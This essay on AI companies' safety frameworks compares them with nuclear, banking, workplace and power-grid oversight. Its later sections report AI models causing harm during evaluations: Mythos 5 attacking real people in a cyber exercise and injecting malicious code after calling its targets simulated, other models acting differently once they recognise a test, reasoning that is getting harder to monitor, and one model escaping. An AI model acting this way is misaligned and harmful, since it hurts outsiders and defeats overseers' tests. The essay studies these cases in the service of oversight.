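Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic first made this commitment in September 2023 and dropped it in version 3.0 in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists the safeguards that the whole industry should adopt, but states, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

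Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor, or if all competitors with such models can make a strong case that theirs are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Neither promise applies if Anthropic has two close competitors, one careful and one careless, which is the kind of race many people worry about most. When neither promise applies, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

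Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. If one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. Governments had acted slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible without their help. The thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies finished.

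Anthropic said that it could have defined the higher safety levels "in ways that made compliance easy to achieve", but that this would have undermined the spirit of its policy. Defining them that way would have been checkbox compliance, because the company would have kept its promise only on paper. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* accepts that being honest about constraints is better than making promises a company won't keep, but warns that other developers may use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

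On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Anthropic did this even though it had replaced its unconditional promise to hold models back with a weaker one nine months earlier.

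OpenAI made an equivalent promise in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, not to release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk after safeguards. It replaced that limit in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a "critical risk" one if a rival had already released something similar. OpenAI also stopped evaluating models' ability to persuade people, an area where its recent models had already reached medium risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

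OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that safety would depend increasingly on real-world safeguards, and described the new requirements for them as stronger. The change is smaller than the headlines implied, because the old limit also took safeguards into account. But previously a model had to meet a fixed rating before release, and now the company had to judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

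The new wording was tested in August 2026, when OpenAI found that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks and paused work on it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company also announced it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the critical rating and set out stronger safeguards for release. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers document their safety case before continuing any major training run, and said that a framework to codify such practices was still in progress. The existing framework did slow the company down, and the episode also shows that a threshold can come up for revision just as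 a model reaches it.

Google DeepMind changed its threshold for models that speed up AI research. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and September 2025 versions. In the first, a model crossed the threshold by "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress from its 2020–2024 rate. In the second, this became "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that needed the strictest measures. It is hard to see how removing the only number sharpened this definition, although the number was just an example and a 2020–2024 baseline would have become dated. In April 2026, version 3.1 merged this category with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* had described the misalignment thresholds in version 3.0 as "intended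 for illustration only".

### Quiet changes and explained ones

Outsiders can judge a change more easily if the company explains it. Anthropic has published a list of changes with each version of its framework and, for recent versions, a copy with every change marked. Its list shows that in May 2025, the month it first activated its "ASL-3" safeguards, it decided that those safeguards did not have to protect a model from theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk compared with large numbers of users getting past its safeguards. Because this record is public, critics can dispute the reasoning or point to the timing.

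Other changes came with less explanation. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in many of its commitments. A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases became "we may notify" them. The final version also left out the draft's numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released between the two versions, exceeded the draft's threshold for cyberattacks.

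Several frameworks now compare a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Google DeepMind's allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This is reasonable because a company that holds back while its rivals don't may lose business without making anyone safer. But if each company in turn accepts 10% more risk than the riskiest model on the market poses, the accepted risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14) without any company breaking its framework.

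### What SB 53 changed

Until January 2026, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked embarrassment. SB 53 now legally requires large developers to follow their frameworks and review them every year. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft.

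For most of these topics, the company only has to describe its approach. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives the law two out of five for governance because it omits basic measures such as board oversight. California Assembly staff noted that amendments to the bill had replaced "safety and security protocols" with "frontier AI frameworks" and simplified what companies had to disclose.

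A law that holds companies to the frameworks they write may encourage them to write vaguer ones. Suppose one company promises four weeks of testing by an outside laboratory before each release, while another promises "appropriate testing". If both test for only two weeks, the first has broken the law and faces a fine, while the second has complied, even though their models had the same tests. When the first company next revises its framework, its lawyers will probably suggest promising "appropriate testing" instead. The company would have to justify the change, but the law sets no standard for a good justification, so citing a need for flexibility might be enough.

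The usual reply is that publication exposes vague promises, because customers, employees and legislators can compare the two frameworks and ask the second company why it won't commit to four weeks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with letting outsiders criticise companies' practices, but objects that it offers no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments. Companies may therefore respond to criticism by improving the wording of their frameworks but not their testing.

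California still has to decide how detailed frameworks must be, according to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues. If it required every framework to name its tests and thresholds, a company could no longer reduce its legal risk by leaving them out, though it could still choose easy ones.

### Frameworks before and after the law

OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had all weakened their frameworks in 2025 before Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Fear of the law's penalties is therefore unlikely to have been the main cause, though the companies knew about the bill. Anthropic made the largest change to its framework after the law took effect, but attributed it to competition and governments' slowness to act.

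Since then, some companies have written a second framework for legal compliance. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before California's law took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for California's law and the EU's code, while its Preparedness Framework continued to include "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". When Stelling and colleagues scored Anthropic, they used the voluntary document because it was more comprehensive.

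This fits the prediction about vaguer words, except that the companies did not have to delete their more ambitious promises. They could leave them in a document that California may have trouble enforcing and give the state a narrower one. Keeping two documents could also have an innocent explanation. Anthropic writes that it wants its policy to stay focused on the worst dangers, such as threats to human existence, while SB 53 covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A company subject to several laws also needs somewhere to put their detailed requirements.

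Google DeepMind's framework offers some evidence against decay. Version 3.0 replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function", and Stelling and colleagues gave it 12% for governance. Version 3.1, released four months after their study, added a governance section. It also added a set of capability levels to track before the existing ones and raised the security standard against misuse. The company may have been responding to critics or to SB 53, which requires a description of internal governance. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, considers the update an improvement but says that the new section is thin and that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

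### When self-written plans have worked

For decades, the law has required companies in some other industries to write their own safety plans, with mixed results. Coglianese and Lazer argued in 2003 that such management-based rules suit industries where companies differ widely and the government can't easily measure the result. They also warned that a company may comply only superficially if its interests differ from the public's, so the regulator has to be able to tell a good plan from a bad one.

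Lori Bennear tested the approach on pollution in a 2007 study. Fourteen American states had required factories to examine their use of toxic chemicals and write a plan to reduce it, usually without making them carry it out. Bennear compared about 31,000 factories across the country and found that toxic releases fell more at those that had to plan, although the effect seemed to fade after about six years. Planning probably helped because a factory that wastes less of a chemical also buys less of it. Federal law also made factories report their releases in pounds every year, so anyone could see whether a factory's self-reported releases fell after it made a plan.

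In a 2009 study, Neil Gunningham and Darren Sinclair found less success among Australian mining companies. Head offices had written sophisticated safety systems, but at mines where workers and local managers distrusted head office, people filled in the forms and worked much as before. Unlike the simulated middle managers in the NIST test, who were stuck because they lacked authority, the managers at these mines had some authority but didn't believe in the system.

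AI companies know far more about their models than any government does, which is a reason to let them write their own plans. But finding a danger in a model rarely saves money the way finding wasted solvent does. According to Constantin, the monitoring that OpenAI introduced after the Hugging Face hack adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

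The interests of companies and the public align most closely in protecting models from theft, since a stolen model can help both criminals and competitors. Companies also make firmer promises about this. When Stelling and colleagues combined the best existing answers, the score was 74% for security against theft and similar threats, but only 40% for safeguards against misuse. They suggest the gap exists because cybersecurity already has established methods, which is probably part of the reason. The median score was 6% for preventing a loss of control over AI, where the methods are least developed and most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

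## Testing results directly, and review by peers

An AI company may faithfully follow a detailed plan to protect its models from thieves, and a thief may still get in. The surest way to find out whether one could is to have someone try. The grid standards only partly require such testing. CIP-010 requires utilities to check their more important systems for weaknesses at least every 15 months, but lets them choose between a "paper" and an "active" assessment. Generally, only high-impact systems need an active one, every three years. Some other industries require much more of this testing.

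### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has staged mock attacks on working nuclear plants since 1991, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. Each plant must be able to defeat a "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attackers to expect, including their equipment and tactics.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how inspectors test a plant's security. They spend a week at the plant, touring the site and using a model of it to play through possible attacks. They then write attack scenarios aimed at the weak points they found, with advice from serving members of US special operations forces. About two weeks later, a trained team carries out the attacks, trying to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core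 or the spent fuel. Both sides use simulated weapons. One group of guards fights the team while a separate group protects the plant from real attacks.

In 2025, the attackers won two of 33 exercises, and one more had a marginal result. In the 1990s, nearly half the plants tested had shown significant weaknesses. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the NRC redesigned the exercises in 2004 and tightened the security rules, and there is no comparison group of untested plants. But according to a 2026 NRC staff paper, the tests still reveal weaknesses "not readily observable through security plans". For example, inspectors have seen guards move in ways that put them at risk of shooting one another.

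These exercises have also had flaws. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2003 that plants had added guards or barriers for them, and that the mock attackers had no training in how terrorists operate. The redesign fixed many of these flaws, but plants still know when an exercise is coming. In 2007, a guard at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania filmed colleagues asleep on duty, which an exercise scheduled in advance would be unlikely to catch.

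The attackers' limited independence is another weak point. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, manages one of the two attack teams, and the plant owners Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both teams to guard against conflicts of interest.

Losing an exercise has mild consequences. Plants lost eight between 2018 and 2025, and every loss led to a "green" finding, the NRC's label for very low significance. A green finding requires the plant to fix the problem but brings no further action. The mild response may be justified, because a heavy fine might make plants fight over the rules of the exercise instead of learning from it. Still, "very low significance" is a poor description of a failure to protect a reactor, even in an exercise.

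The test will soon lose much of its independence. In 2025, the Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to stop leading the exercises. NRC staff proposed keeping them but letting plants help write the scenarios. Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* reports that this would cut inspection time from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that the commissioners went further than the staff and decided that after 2028 each plant will run its own exercise while the NRC watches.

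The NRC argues that plants have become much better defended and that exercises in which they are more involved will focus on finding their own deficiencies. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects that Congress required the programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and links the NRC's decision to political interference. The staff paper lists three protections against conflicts of interest (an independent attack team, standard equipment and scenarios that the NRC writes) and states that none applies when the NRC observes a plant's own exercise. Staff have until June 2028 to plan the change, according to the NRC, so they could still add such protections. Without them, a plant could choose an attack it knows it can stop, and the exercise would become checkbox compliance.

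### Simulated attacks on banks

British banks face a similar test from hackers. The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a closely related scheme, TIBER-EU, in 2018. In both, a small group inside the bank agrees with the authorities on which services to test, such as payments. A specialist company then studies who is likely to attack that bank and how. Testers use its findings to spend weeks trying to break into the bank's live systems.

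The bank's security staff don't know a test is under way, so they can't rehearse for it. If the testers get stuck, the group that knows about the test can give them a "leg-up", such as a working password, so the test also covers the inner defences. Afterwards the testers and defenders go through the attack together, and the bank draws up a repair plan that its supervisor can follow up.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which took effect in January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the financial companies that authorities select. Each company must hold one at least every three years, with at least 12 weeks of active attack. The largest banks must use outside testers. Other companies may use their own staff, but must bring in outsiders for every third test.

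No public study shows that tested banks suffer fewer break-ins, partly because the results are confidential. The best available evidence for the tests is that they find real problems. The Bank of England publishes anonymous summaries, which have repeatedly described weak passwords, staff with more access than they need, and employees testers could trick. These banks almost certainly had written policies against all three. The problems could recur because banks learn slowly, or just because the Bank of England tests different banks each year.

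A bank usually hires and pays its testers, so it could choose a lenient team or steer them away from its weakest systems. The authorities limit this by approving the scope and setting standards for testers. They also don't grade the exercise as pass or fail, so a bank loses little if the testers succeed. Without a failing grade, the supervisor's follow-up matters more, because a bank could otherwise file the report without fixing anything.

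### Inspections chosen by lottery

The nuclear and bank tests have no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much they improved safety. The effect of workplace inspections in California is easier to measure, because the state's safety regulator, Cal/OSHA, randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect between 1996 and 2006. Its inspectors look for hazards such as unguarded machines, and can order repairs and impose fines.

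Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. These estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of about 2% to 18% for injuries and 8% to 51% for costs.

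The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that companies keep for the regulator. An inspection gives nobody a new reason to file or hide a claim, but it can change what companies log. Levine (2012) explained to a congressional subcommittee that inspectors often find incomplete logs and order the company to improve them, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries when it only improves record-keeping. After federal regulators fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates that very large factories reported more than doubled.

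Inspected companies did not perform noticeably worse. By 2006, 4.4% of them had closed, compared with 5.6% of the others. The estimated change in employment was a rise of 2.7%, with an interval from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%, so large job losses are unlikely. The estimated change in sales was close to zero, but the interval extended to a fall of 8.4%, so the study could have missed a sizeable loss. Levine put the savings in compensation at about $33,000 per inspection over five years. He also estimated total savings of $98,000 to $197,000, including indirect costs such as lost production, but this relied on a survey of executives' guesses about those costs.

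A Department of Labor review rated the evidence that inspections caused the improvement as only "moderate". The researchers did not have the lists from which Cal/OSHA had randomly picked workplaces, so they built their own comparison group. The same team later studied a federal lottery covering 13,251 workplaces. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded this work, reports that serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection, with a p-value of 0.07, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that each federal inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The two figures probably differ in part because regulators later inspected about a quarter of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which makes the 3% figure understate the effect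 of an inspection.

Choosing sites by lottery is a good way to learn whether inspections work, but not the best way to decide where to send inspectors. Johnson and colleagues calculated that the federal regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the sites where inspections were likely to prevent the most. In Gujarat, too, inspectors found more of the worst polluters when they chose the plants themselves.

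### Peer review after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators misread their instruments and cut off cooling water, and part of the core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a similar valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and operators had made a similar mistake, but the warning had not reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission concluded that the industry and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had come to equate meeting regulations with safety. It called on the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence.

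The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, and every company operating a commercial nuclear plant joined. About every two years, an INPO team that includes staff from other companies' plants spends around two weeks at each site. The team watches operators and maintenance crews work and compares what they do with the industry's best practice, which is often stricter than the regulations. An experienced operator can tell whether a crew understands its equipment, which many of the utilities' CIP auditors reportedly couldn't do.

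INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how it reported the results to chief executives at a private meeting. A poor rating embarrasses a chief executive in front of peers, and the chief executive is the one person who can order changes. It also raises the company's premiums, because the ratings go to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the operators own.

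Rees took his title from the operators' shared fate. After Three Mile Island, they expected that another serious accident anywhere would bring new rules for everyone and might end nuclear power in the United States. Under the federal Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator also has to contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, as of the 2023 adjustment. A company with ten well-run reactors could owe nearly $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Before competition reached the power industry in the 1990s, operators also had little to lose by teaching each other.

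American reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90% in the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. Higher output does not necessarily mean greater safety, however. It is also hard to tell how much INPO contributed, because the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, better companies bought many of the weaker plants, and every operator joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

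Peer pressure sometimes needed the regulator's backing. INPO had criticised the management of Peach Bottom for years before the NRC shut the plant in 1987 because operators were sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's president and chief executive both left soon afterwards. Rees argued that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close plants.

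Reviewers who know an industry well can also share its blind spots. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither reviewers from INPO, the industry's own oversight body, nor NRC inspectors had caught it. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which encourages plants to be frank but means the public has to trust INPO without being able to check its work.

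### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe. In 2009, an official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that this danger had existed in the aircraft for decades, and that a recent safety case should have found it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the crash. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. On paper, the arrangement had an expert author, an outside check and a customer that could ground the fleet.

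But nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they set out to document that conclusion. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", while giving the impression that it had finished the job. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports, and the ministry's team accepted it. Haddon-Cave called the safety case a paperwork exercise and "a lamentable job from start to finish". Nobody reopened the safety case even after a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in 2004.

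He wanted to keep safety cases, but as shorter "risk cases" whose writers would look for dangers instead of arguing that the aircraft was safe. The safety cases that OpenAI has proposed for training runs would be the same kind of argument. The Nimrod's history suggests giving somebody outside the project the job of proving the argument wrong, and the time and access to do it.

### How AI testing compares

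The successful checks are hard to rehearse for, and the people who run them don't answer to whoever is being tested. The results go to someone with the power to act on them, and someone makes sure the problems are fixed. As the table shows, few of the checks have all of these features in full.

| Check | Chance to rehearse | Who does the testing | Who can act on the result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
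| Nuclear mock attack, led by the NRC | Some: the plant knows the dates | NRC, with an attack team that the industry manages | The plant and the NRC | The plant must fix the weakness |
| Bank attack simulation | Little: defenders don't know about it | Usually outsiders whom the bank hires | The bank and its supervisor | A repair plan |
| California inspection | Little | State inspectors | The employer and the state | Repairs and possible fines |
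| INPO review | Some: the plant knows the dates | INPO staff and other operators | Chief executives and the insurer | Repairs, or higher premiums |
| Nimrod safety case | Not applicable: nobody ran a test | The manufacturer | Ministry of Defence | Nothing for many open hazards |
| UK government test of an AI model | Some: the model may recognise a test | Government researchers | Mainly the developer | Whatever the developer decides |
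| EU AI Office evaluation | Some: the model may recognise a test | The Office, or experts it appoints | The Office | Measures the Office requests |

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the most active government tester of AI models among those whose work is public. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists tests of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, some run with its American counterpart CAISI, and experiments on whether models would sabotage safety research. AISI has also attacked the internal monitors that leading AI companies use to watch their own models, the nearest AI equivalent of a mock attack on a plant. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off, to learn the worst that a model could do.

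Like METR, AISI doesn't rely on developers' money but needs their permission to test an unreleased model. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, notes that Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena accepts that Anthropic may have made both decisions in good faith, but argues that regulators should not have to rely on good faith.

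When testing is voluntary, it is also hard to tell whether it makes companies safer. Levine warned Congress about this problem using the example of a workplace-safety programme whose members had far fewer injuries than their industries' averages. Companies needed a low injury rate to join, so the figures couldn't show that the programme had made anyone safer. Likewise, the AI companies most willing to let outsiders test their systems may be the ones that were already careful.

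The EU has gone further, and since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and request corrective measures. It can run an evaluation when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can fine a company that refuses access, and can ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Hungary has also proposed placing EU safety teams inside the laboratories. The AI Office's powers are only four months old, and it may test very little if it reads documents first and tests only when they fall short.

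Peer review would be harder to copy, because AI companies compete directly and none has to help pay for a disaster that another causes. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025 and published the results, so it is possible. The companies also share some risk, because a catastrophe at one would probably bring strict rules for all. A law like Price-Anderson would increase that shared risk by making each developer liable for part of the damage the others cause, though it would have to avoid penalizing careful companies so heavily that they left the market.

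### Who decides what counts as safe

The NRC tells a nuclear plant which attackers it has to defeat, whereas AI companies largely choose for themselves which dangers to test for and what results would be acceptable. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office is therefore enforcing definitions it has little power over. The EU's code of practice sets the stages at which a company must disclose information, but lets the company decide much of what counts as relevant and as a good enough justification.

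Her examples come mostly from OpenAI's report on its GPT-6 Astra model. When Astra refused a dangerous request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as success at the task, assuming the model could have done it. This is cautious, since it risks overstating the danger rather than missing it, but it reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse, not a measurement. OpenAI also reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, and released the model anyway because it considered the model's alignment the main safeguard. Better tests alone could not have settled whether the release was acceptable.

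Martino Lena thinks the technology moves too fast for regulators to set fixed standards. She proposes that the AI Office instead publish a list of the points where developers have to make such judgements, and require each company to record what it decided and why. The Office could then compare companies and challenge the outliers. This would make hidden choices visible and make it much harder for a company to leave out an awkward one. But the company, or its language model, would still write the answers.

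A regulator could instead define a few dangers itself, as the NRC does, and leave companies to judge the rest. For model theft, it could set an outcome-based rule specifying the kind of attacker a company must be able to keep out, then test compliance by sending a team to attempt a theft.

### When the model recognises the test

A guard who knows that an attack is an exercise may be more alert than usual. An AI model may also behave differently when it detects a test, and this is harder to deal with because the test itself usually contains the clues. In April 2026, UK AISI called this an important limitation of its work on whether models would sabotage safety research.

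A test in July 2026 showed how much direct testing matters. AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with access to the open internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to insert malicious code into a real software project after stating that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. AISI said no real-world harm resulted.

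Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then built 100 simulated exercises to see whether other models would do the same. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, while Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in fewer than 1%. But the newer models also suspected far more often that their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. AISI's researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models were better behaved or just better at recognising the test.

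Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but in only 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of tests, evaluators will measure a rate of

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

If the next version recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise the same, the evaluators will measure about 1.1%. The score will have improved by more than 40%, though the model behaves the same in real use. The evaluators could count only the runs where the model did not recognise the test, but that would leave them with ten out of 1,000. A model might also recognise a test without writing down that it has.

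Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may do things to people it believes are simulated that it would not do to real people. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results it saw were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 had made the same excuse when the people were real.

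Asking a model what it would do cannot replace observing what it does. In simulated replays of the July incident, six of the seven models often went ahead with the attack in situations where, when asked separately, they said it would harm real people. A model's answer, like a company's written policy, may be correct but have little effect on what happens.

More realistic tests would be harder for a model to recognise, but they can do damage. AISI's exercise was realistic partly because it had a live internet connection, which also let the model reach outsiders. AISI no longer includes that connection by default and has added stronger barriers and monitoring. Nuclear plants solve a similar problem by keeping a second group of guards on duty. Developers can also look inside a model. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to recognising a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the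 model misbehaved somewhat more often in some cases. Outside evaluators rarely have the access to do this, so a regulator that wants to rely on such tests would have to require developers to provide it.

Testing a company's defences avoids much of the difficulty, because the test can be run without alerting the people and systems under attack. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes and outlined a compulsory one for AI developers, in which government teams would try to break into the developers' systems. They rate it as the most secure of their four options and the most burdensome for industry. These tests would show whether thieves can steal a model, but not how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

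## Whether the standards made the grid safer, and how far the comparison reaches

No published study measures whether the NERC CIP standards changed how often attackers got into grid equipment. A mock attack can show whether one nuclear plant or bank is well defended, but nobody has published a similar test of NERC CIP as a whole, such as trying to break into utilities that must follow the standards and comparable ones that don't have to. The evidence consists of expert opinion, reconstructions of attacks and rough comparisons between industries.

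Critics say the standards led utilities to spend money on audits that they would otherwise have spent on better defences. Supporters reply that many utilities would not have spent that money on security at all, so the standards set a minimum that would not otherwise exist.

### The case for a minimum

The period when the grid's standards were voluntary supports the defenders. Mitch and colleagues at the research organisation RAND write that NERC pressed Congress for the power to enforce its standards because some companies didn't fully follow them. NERC, an industry body, presumably wanted the power to fine its own members because persuasion wasn't enough. But this history is mostly about general reliability, so it is only indirect evidence on cybersecurity.

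*Beyond the IT Checklist* (Jablonski, Wells and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 industry survey in which 69% of American defence contractors claimed to comply with a NIST standard for protecting sensitive data, but only 30% had passed a verified assessment. Some of the others may not have been assessed yet, so the gap between claimed and actual compliance could be smaller.

Aaron Clark-Ginsberg and Rebecca Slayton studied NERC CIP in a project that sought confidential interviews with technical experts, compliance officers and regulators. When they began, there was no consensus on whether the standards worked, according to *Regulation and Power Grid Resilience*, the project's page at Stanford University's CISAC. They concluded that the standards had reduced many but not all cybersecurity risks and may at times have made them worse, according to CIRI's summary, *Regulating Complex Critical Infrastructure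 Risks* (2019). This conclusion is a judgement about risks and does not measure the number of break-ins.

In *Beyond regulatory capture*, the same two researchers argue that people in an industry develop part of their expertise while debating the rules, rather than having it all before regulators arrive. Sahin and colleagues note that work on the CIP standards helped bring together office-computing staff and the engineers who run physical equipment. A utility could keep that benefit even if the procedure the two groups wrote together was useless.

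Sahin's 22 participants all saw the standards as a baseline of security, and one called them "the best of what is out there". They all worked with the standards for a living, and some were consultants whose clients need help with compliance, so their agreement should count for somewhat less. But critics also concede that the standards improved security. *How can we effectively regulate grid security?* warns that people may soon think the standards do more harm than good, but says they undoubtedly made the grid much more secure. The Heritage Foundation's *Plotting a More Confident Course* claimed that most experts thought the standards were not producing the necessary protection, but the standards could have fallen short of that and still improved security.

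### What the standards might have done in Ukraine

On 23 December 2015, hackers remotely switched off substations in Ukraine and left about 230,000 people without electricity for several hours. Ted Gutierrez, who managed NERC CIP products at the training company SANS, examined each stage of the attack and asked which CIP requirements might have helped. The table gives the main stages. The last column is a rough estimate based on how the attackers worked, because Gutierrez did not rank the requirements.

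| What the attackers did | Relevant CIP requirement | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed staff documents that contained malware | Security training (CIP-004) and malware defences (CIP-007) | Small, because most computers used for email would be outside the standards |
| Stole real passwords from the office network and used them to enter the control network | Restricted entry points and a second login check (CIP-005) | Large, because a stolen password would not have been enough |
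| Took over operators' screens and opened circuit breakers | Disabling remote access that nobody needs (CIP-007) | Moderate, if the company had recognised that it didn't need the access |
| Wiped computers and ruined the devices that connected them to substations | Detection of unauthorised software (CIP-007 and CIP-010); backups and recovery plans (CIP-009) | Uncertain for detection, but recovery might have been faster |
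| Cut backup power at one site or more to slow the recovery | Usually none | None |

The second login check is the most convincing item. A company also can't provide it just by writing a document, because the system either requires the extra code or lets the user in without it. The training and recovery plans would have depended much more on how seriously the company took them.

Gutierrez was writing with hindsight, when almost any security measure can look relevant, and he had a professional interest in the standards. He mostly claimed only that the measures "might" have helped. The larger problem, which he acknowledged, is that the attackers hit local distribution networks, and the standards would seldom have covered similar facilities in the United States. His analysis is therefore evidence that the required controls can work, but not that they protected most American customers.

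### The attacks and failures the rules missed

Joe Weiss starts from the same limit on scope but reaches a much harsher conclusion. In Control Global's *The NERC CIPs continue to expose the grid to significant cyber vulnerabilities* (2016), he argues that every version of the standards would have left out the problems behind the Ukrainian attack. He writes that many utilities consciously ignore cybersecurity for equipment outside the standards. He also complains that the standards don't require utilities to remove malware. CIP-007 does require them to mitigate the threat from any malicious code they detect, but they can choose how.

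After the attack in Ukraine, FERC asked whether it should require control centres to disconnect from the internet and run only approved programs. NERC replied that existing rules already dealt with much of the risk and that disconnection could disrupt data exchange and patching. Three trade associations said the lessons from Ukraine had helped validate the standards. Weiss was right to object, because the attack hit equipment that the standards don't cover and so is poor evidence that they work.

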